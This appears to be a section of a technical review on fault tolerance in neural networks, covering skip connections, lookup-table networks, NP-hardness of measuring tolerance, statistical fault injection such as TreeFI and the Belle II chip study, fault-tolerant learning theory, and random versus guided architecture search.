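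Gaier and Ha changed all the weights together, so their test doesn't measure tolerance of independent weight faults. Suppose a network compares two signals of 3 and 2, each multiplied by a weight. If both share the same weight, the first signal is larger whether that weight is 0.5 or 2. But if a fault reduces only the first weight from 1 to 0.5, the signals become 1.5 and 2, and the second is larger. Gaier and Ha's networks did much worse when each connection had its own random weight. Their method does show that much of a network's ability can come from its layout.

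### Tolerant designs made by hand

Engineers were changing network layouts to improve tolerance long before automated search. Liu and colleagues describe methods that copy critical units or add a spare unit that can take over from any other. Another method replaces the usual single output per class with an error-correcting code spread over several outputs. Such methods can be hard to apply. Schorn and colleagues point out that one tool finds the critical units by exhaustive simulation, which isn't feasible for a large network.

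Skip connections are a simple way to protect a network against the loss of a whole section. *ResiliNet* (Yousefpour et al., 2020) applies them to networks spread over several computers. If three computers each run part of a network in sequence and the middle one fails, the third normally receives nothing. A skip connection from the first to the third lets some information through. The third part must also learn to use this unfamiliar input, so ResiliNet simulates computer failures during training, much as dropout silences units.

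Skip connections, like the residual connections in language models, help most when the part they bypass outputs only zeros. If it outputs wrong values instead, those are still added to the signal, which is why Schorn and colleagues' index penalises additions. In the analogue experiments, layouts with two or three skip connections tended to be more tolerant than those with fewer or more.

A more radical approach replaces weights with lookup tables. In the networks studied in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, each unit uses a few binary inputs as an address in a small table of stored bits. A unit with six inputs has a table of 64 bits, one for each combination of inputs, and outputs the bit stored for the combination it receives. Training sets the stored bits. In the last layer, each class has a group of tables, and the network predicts the class whose tables output the most ones.

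A flipped bit changes only one table entry, so it affects a six-input unit for one of its 64 input combinations. The paper presents this as an exponential gain from larger tables, which is true for a single fault, but larger tables also contain more bits that can fail. If each bit has a 10% chance of flipping, the entry a unit reads is wrong 10% of the time, whatever the table's size.

The networks' tolerance at high fault rates must therefore depend heavily on the fact that no error can change a total by more than one vote. Suppose each class has 100 tables, and the correct class gets 80 votes and its nearest rival 30. If 10% of the bits in these tables flip, the correct class keeps about 72 of its votes and gains about two from tables that should have output zero, for a total of about 74. The rival rises to about 34. With 20% flipped, the totals are about 68 and 38. The lead disappears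 only at 50%, when every table is equally likely to be right or wrong. Errors in earlier layers cause further errors by sending later units to the wrong table entry.

On four small tasks, including digit recognition and spotting spoken keywords, flipping 10% of the bits lowered the lookup networks' accuracy by about 2%, and flipping 20% lowered it by 8%. Convolutional networks with floating-point weights did no better than guessing when only 1% of their bits flipped. The convolutional networks weren't trained with injected faults, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap such training could close. The experiments also flipped bits independently, whereas a real defect can damage a whole row of memory at once.

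*From Arithmetic to Logic* also found that wider networks were less tolerant, the opposite of the result for stuck weights in FTT-NAS. With one bit in 100,000 flipped, a digit network with 1,024 hidden units lost nearly 40% of its accuracy, while one with 64 units lost little. This is probably because the networks used 32-bit floating-point weights, and flipping a weight's top exponent bit can make it enormous. At this fault rate, such a flip occurs in at most about half of all trials with the narrow network, while about eight occur per trial with the wide one. A stuck weight in FTT-NAS can't exceed a fixed limit, so the other weights may outweigh it.

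Designers can therefore gain from extra width only if they also limit how wrong a single part can be. Lookup tables impose that limit very strictly, but they reduce accuracy somewhat when no faults occur. They have not yet replaced large convolutional networks or transformers, although *From Arithmetic to Logic* cites a vision transformer with some lookup-based parts.

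## Is the space of configurations too large to search?

The searches in the previous section scored only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts, and they tested each one under only a tiny fraction of the faults it could have. This suggests an argument that such searches cannot succeed. It has three premises:

1. There are far too many designs to try them all.
2. Each design can fail in far too many ways to test them all.
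3. Nothing short of trying them all would show which designs are tolerant.

If all three are true, a search can find a tolerant design only by luck, and nobody could confirm that it had.

The argument combines partial statements from several works. Piuri found the equations for masking a fault infeasible to solve "apart from very simple networks". El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that the number of possible sets of failed units explodes as a network grows, and *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* makes the same point about searching for critical units. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) calls exhaustive fault testing intractable for modern models. But each of the four works then uses a shortcut, which contradicts the third premise in practice.

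### Counting designs and faults

*FTT-NAS* arrives at its total of about 10²⁵ layouts by multiplying choices. Each cell has four nodes to design. The first can take a signal from two earlier nodes, the next from three, then four, then five, which makes 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120 combinations. Each of the four signals also passes through one of 11 operations, which makes 11⁴ combinations. Every node takes two signals, which squares the total, and the search designs two types of cell, which squares it again:

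(120 × 11⁴)⁴ ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴.

Some of these layouts are duplicates, because swapping a node's two inputs changes nothing, but removing them would shrink the total by at most a factor of 256. A million computers that each tested one layout per second would need about 300 billion years to test the full list.

Weights add far more possibilities. The network that *FTT-NAS* found for stuck weights has 2.71 million parameters. At eight bits each, they have 256^2,710,000 possible settings, a number with about 6.5 million digits.

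The number of possible fault patterns is large too. If each of n units can either work or fall silent, there are 2ⁿ patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for only 100 units. Limiting the number of faults reduces this count, but still leaves too many patterns to search in a large model. If Qwen2.5-72B has 1.1 billion neurons, as *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports, there are about 2.2 × 10²⁶ ways to silence three of them. Using the usual count of 2.4 million hidden units, there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ ways.

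The first two premises are therefore true. But the size of a space doesn't determine how hard it is to search. Finding a name in an alphabetical list of a million takes about 20 comparisons, while in a shuffled list it can take a million. Ordinary training finds good weights among those 256^2,710,000 settings because the gradient shows how to improve the current ones, so training can skip most of the others. The argument depends on the third premise, that designs and faults have no such structure for a search to use.

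### What the NP-hardness result proves

El-Mhamdi and colleagues provide the best mathematical support for the third premise. They proved that even approximating a network's average error under random unit failures is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of difficult problems, including many in scheduling and routing. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

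The proof starts from subset sum, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to zero. For the list 3, −5, 2 and 7, the answer is yes, because 3 − 5 + 2 = 0. No known method solves the problem quickly for every list.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues feed the numbers into a small network. One unit checks whether the inputs add up to at least zero, a second checks whether they add up to at most zero, and a third outputs 1 only if both are true. The network therefore outputs 1 exactly when its inputs add up to zero. When inputs fail at random, each fault pattern silences some of the numbers and leaves a group of others. Averaging the output over every pattern amounts to checking every group, so an average above zero means that some group adds up to zero. (The published proof leaves out the pattern in which every input fails, which also gives a sum of zero. Subtracting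 that pattern's probability corrects this.)

To cover approximate answers as well, the proof multiplies the network's output by

2ε / pᴹ,

where ε is the permitted error, p the probability that an input fails and M the number of inputs. With 50 inputs, p = 1% and ε = 0.01, the multiplier is 2 × 10⁹⁸. Without it, the rarest fault patterns would have no noticeable effect on the average.

No practical network resembles this one. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it rules out a method that is fast and accurate for every network. A method can still be fast and accurate for the networks people train. The approximation described earlier is one example, though only for networks that meet its assumptions.

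The theorem is also about measuring a given network's tolerance, which is a different problem from finding a tolerant network. A designer can choose a network whose tolerance is easy to calculate, such as one built from von Neumann's voting circuits, and ignore those that are hard to assess.

Finally, the multiplier works only because the proof's network can produce outputs of any size. But a failure rate always lies between 0 and 1, and random trials can estimate it quickly.

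### Estimating a failure rate from random trials

Suppose an engineer wants to know how often random faults make a network give a wrong answer. In each trial, a program draws a fault pattern from the fault model and an input from the task, runs the damaged network and records whether the answer is wrong. The share of wrong answers is an estimate of the failure rate. A general rule called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the estimate is within ε of the true rate, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if the number of independent trials is at least

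ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, this is ln(40) / 0.0002, or 18,445 trials. The formula pollsters commonly use, which relies on the bell curve, gives 9,604.

Neither formula includes the size of the network or the number of fault patterns. Similarly, an opinion poll with a given sample size is about as accurate for a large country as for a city. Each trial takes longer on a larger network, but the engineer doesn't need more trials. Greater precision does require more. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points takes 100 times as many trials, or about 1.8 million.

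The third premise is therefore false for random damage. Researchers can learn how often a network fails without testing every fault pattern, as long as the fault model matches the faults that occur in use.

### Statistical fault injection

Hardware engineers call this approach statistical fault injection. Bires and colleagues used it to study single bit flips in the activations of DeiT models, which are transformers that classify images. The table compares their method, TreeFI, with an earlier sampling method.

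| Model | Possible faults | Trials with the earlier method | Trials with TreeFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 58.1 million | 1.66 million | 34,816 |
| DeiT-Small | 116.2 million | 1.75 million | 24,254 |
| DeiT-Base | 232.4 million | 1.78 million | 26,970 |

The number of possible faults quadruples from the smallest model to the largest, but the earlier method needs only 7% more trials, and TreeFI needs fewer. The earlier method's totals are far above 18,445 because both methods estimate a separate failure rate, with 99% confidence, for every layer and bit position.

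TreeFI saves trials by taking account of the value that each flip changes. In a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸ but turns 2 into 0. The program first records the values that occur in each layer of the undamaged network. For each bit position, it then divides these values into intervals in which a flip has a similar effect on the number, and gives each interval a risk score r between 0 and 1. The number of trials in an interval is proportional to

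W × √(r(1 − r)),

where W is the share of values that fall in the interval. An interval gets few trials if its values are rare or if the result of a flip is easy to predict.

Suppose 90% of a layer's values lie in an interval with a risk score of 0.02 and the other 10% in one with a score of 0.5. The formula gives 0.126 and 0.05, so 72% of the trials go to the first interval and 28% to the second. If none of the flips in the first interval cause a failure and 40% of those in the second do, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 40% = 4%. Pooling the trials would give about 11%, because the second interval gets 28% of the trials but contains only 10% of the values.

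Bires and colleagues checked TreeFI on ResNet8, an image network small enough for them to test all 9.4 million possible activation faults. TreeFI needed 34,934 trials and 28 minutes, while the earlier method took more than seven hours. TreeFI's average errors stayed within the one-percentage-point target and were smaller than the earlier method's in the most vulnerable layers.

The saving depends on the risk scores, which the program calculates from how much a number changes, without checking the effect on the network's answer. Bires and colleagues tried 88 combinations of settings for these scores on ResNet8, and 28 of them missed the one-point target somewhere in the network. Every combination with a gradual risk curve met the target, so the researchers recommend starting with a curve of that kind. On a large model, a user has no exhaustive test to show whether the settings are poor.

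Their experiments also cover only one flip at a time. The general sampling formula allows any number of faults per trial, but TreeFI's intervals don't account for flips that do harm only in combination.

Testing even single faults can take too long if each trial is slow. In *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger*, Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues (2026) simulated the circuits of a chip in the Belle II particle-physics experiment. The chip runs a neural network that helps decide, within millionths of a second, which collisions to record. Its circuits contain 211,245 signals. Testing one fault in each signal would have taken about 488 days, even with simulations running in parallel. At that speed, testing every pair of signals would take about 141,000 years.

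Instead, they injected many random faults into each run, an average of 56 in the tests of the whole chip. With a few thousand runs for each target, the 95% margins of error were between 1.2 and 1.9 percentage points. The faults came far more often than radiation would cause, and only about one of the 5,908 runs on the whole chip didn't fail. Engineers can therefore use the results to compare the chip's parts, but not to predict how long the chip will last in service.

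Sotiropoulos and colleagues checked for stalled circuits and for output that later equipment couldn't read, but did not measure whether the network's answers were right. The average time to failure was 110.4 microseconds with the experiment's existing checks and 44.1 microseconds with extra checks between the stages of the calculation, because the existing checks detected many failures late. More runs with the existing checks would have made the average more precise but would not have corrected this error.

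The extra checks also showed that, at equal fault rates, the circuits that prepare the neural network's input failed sooner than the network itself, after an average of 30.3 microseconds compared with 46.8.

### Fatal patterns that sampling misses

Random trials measure how often a network fails, but they can't prove that it never will. If 18,445 trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.016%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

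As calculated earlier, if each output fails 1% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B loses all three of its critical outputs once in a million cases. A run of 18,445 trials has less than a 2% chance of including such a case. Missing the case hardly affects the estimated failure rate if the damage is random, but an attacker who knew the three outputs could cause the same failure every time.

The search in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* can find such groups. It tests only groups made up of the highest-ranked units, so with ten units it tests at most ten of the 1,023 possible groups. But if masking were fatal only when it included both the fourth- and ninth-ranked units, the search would find nothing until it had masked the top nine, and it would then report all nine as the fatal group.

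A successful search therefore sets an upper limit on the size of the smallest fatal group, but no lower limit. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* tests every combination of the four critical units in two small Llama models, and treats the results as evidence that it found the minimal set. The tests show that no three of those units are enough to cause collapse, but they don't cover any other group of three. Similarly, the 45 units that crippled Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct may be many more than necessary.

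It is much harder to prove that no small group of units is fatal than to find a fatal one. Qwen2.5-72B's hidden units form about 2.8 trillion pairs. At 1,000 tests per second, checking every pair would take about 89 years, and checking every group of three would take about 70 million years. A worst-case bound, such as El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's, covers every group without any testing, but it is often too pessimistic to be useful. The third premise is therefore much stronger for targeted damage, at least in trained networks not designed to be easy to check.

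### How many training examples does tolerance take?

A large number of fault patterns could also make a tolerant network harder to learn from data. In *A Theory of Fault-Tolerant Learning*, Wu, Wang and Grama (2024) calculated how many training examples a learner needs to choose a network that performs almost as well under faults as the best one in a given set, such as all networks with the same layout.

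Their answer depends on whether the faults are random or targeted. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way, and ε is the allowed gap from the best candidate.

| Faults | Training examples needed |
|---|---|
| None | V / ε² |
| Random | V / ε² |
| Targeted, with B possible patterns | BV / ε² |
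| Targeted deletion of any connections | (dLN³ + L²N⁴ + d²N²) / ε² |

Random faults don't increase the number of examples needed if every damaged network is also one of the candidates. Targeted faults can increase that number in proportion to the number of patterns, and Wu and colleagues prove that no learning method can avoid this in general.

Their proof uses a set of candidates chosen to make learning hard. With B = 100, there are 300 possible inputs, but only 200 occur in service. The correct answer is always 0. Each candidate has 100 vulnerable inputs, on which some fault can make it answer 1. The best candidate is the one whose vulnerable inputs are exactly the 100 that never occur. To find it, the learner has to work out which inputs those are, and after 100 examples it has seen at most half of the 200 that do occur. If B is ten times as large, the learner needs about ten times as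 many examples.

Real faults have more structure than this. The last row of the table applies to networks of on-off units in which an attacker may delete any set of connections. The network has d inputs and L layers, each with N units except the last, which has a single output unit. When d = 10, L = 3 and N = 10, the network has 210 connections, so there are about 1.6 × 10⁶³ possible deletions. The expression in brackets is only 130,000.

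The number stays small because setting a weight to zero has the same effect on a unit's sum as setting the corresponding input to zero, so the damaged unit behaves like an intact unit given a different input. A unit of this kind can respond to a set of inputs in only a limited number of ways, so the number of ways it can respond to deletions is also limited.

The theory covers how many training examples the learner needs, but not how much computing time. In principle, the learner has to find the worst fault pattern for every candidate on every example, and Wu and colleagues leave open how to do this efficiently. They suggest sampling faults instead, much as fault-injection training does, but this has the same weakness against an attacker as that training.

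### Finding a good design by chance

Random sampling also works for designs. If a share s of all designs is good enough, the probability that n random designs include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

| Share of designs that are good enough | Random designs needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

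The number of designs a search needs to sample depends on the share that are good, not on the total. A random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the top 1%, whether there are 10,000 designs or 9.5 × 10²⁴.

The engineer still has to find the best of the 299 designs. If each estimated failure rate has a 5% chance of being off by more than one percentage point, about 15 of the 299 estimates could be. Increasing the number of trials per design from 18,445 to about 47,000 gives 95% confidence that every estimate is within one point. The whole search then takes about 14 million trials. With at least 90% probability, the design with the lowest estimated failure rate fails at most two percentage points more often than the worst design in the top 1%.

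Fourteen million trials is a lot, but far fewer than it would take to test all 9.5 × 10²⁴ layouts with 2ⁿ fault patterns each. Training may take longer than testing. At one hour per design, training 299 designs would take about 12 days on one machine. Training that many large language models would be prohibitively expensive. A two-point allowance may also be too generous for equipment that people's lives depend on.

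### Does guided search beat random search?

Random search can work, so it is a useful baseline for judging more sophisticated methods. *FTT-NAS* compared its searched network with five random layouts for each kind of fault. Five random layouts have only a 41% chance of including a layout from the top 10%, and about a 5% chance of including one from the top 1%. Even if the search had picked its layout at random, that layout would beat all five one time in six.

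The searched networks did best in both comparisons, which would happen by chance about one time in 36. This is reasonable evidence that the search helped, although the network for stuck weights was also the largest in its group. The result doesn't show that good layouts are rare, because even if 45% of layouts were as good as the searched one, five random picks would include none of them 5% of the time.

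Good layouts seem to be more common when the faults are stuck weights than when they are faulty activations, so random search has a better chance of finding one. After training with faulty activations, the random layouts scored between 17.4% and 79.7% when tested without faults, compared with 88.6% for the searched network, and some had barely learned the task. After training with stuck weights, all five random layouts scored at least 84.7% without faults, and three came within nine points of the searched network when 8% of the weights were stuck.

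The comparison seems fair to random search in terms of computing time. The search ran for 100 passes through the training data, as did the training of each of the five random layouts, so the layouts together probably took more computing time than the search.

Random search also came close to the best possible layout in Bessalah and colleagues' exhaustive test, but there it used a trained scorer.

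### When the best designs are not good enough

A design in the top 1% can still be inadequate. In the *FTT-NAS* comparison with random layouts, no network reached 70% accuracy with 8% of its weights stuck. If a user needs 90% and no design in the space reaches it, neither random nor guided search can succeed.

The remedy is to change the space of configurations. Widening the searched network made it more tolerant of those faults, but the search couldn't have found this improvement because it kept the width fixed. A designer can also add copies and take a majority vote among them.

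Hardware limits how many copies a design can use. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that three copies of the Belle II design wouldn't fit on one chip, and that spreading them over several chips would make the system too slow to meet its 4.4-microsecond deadline.
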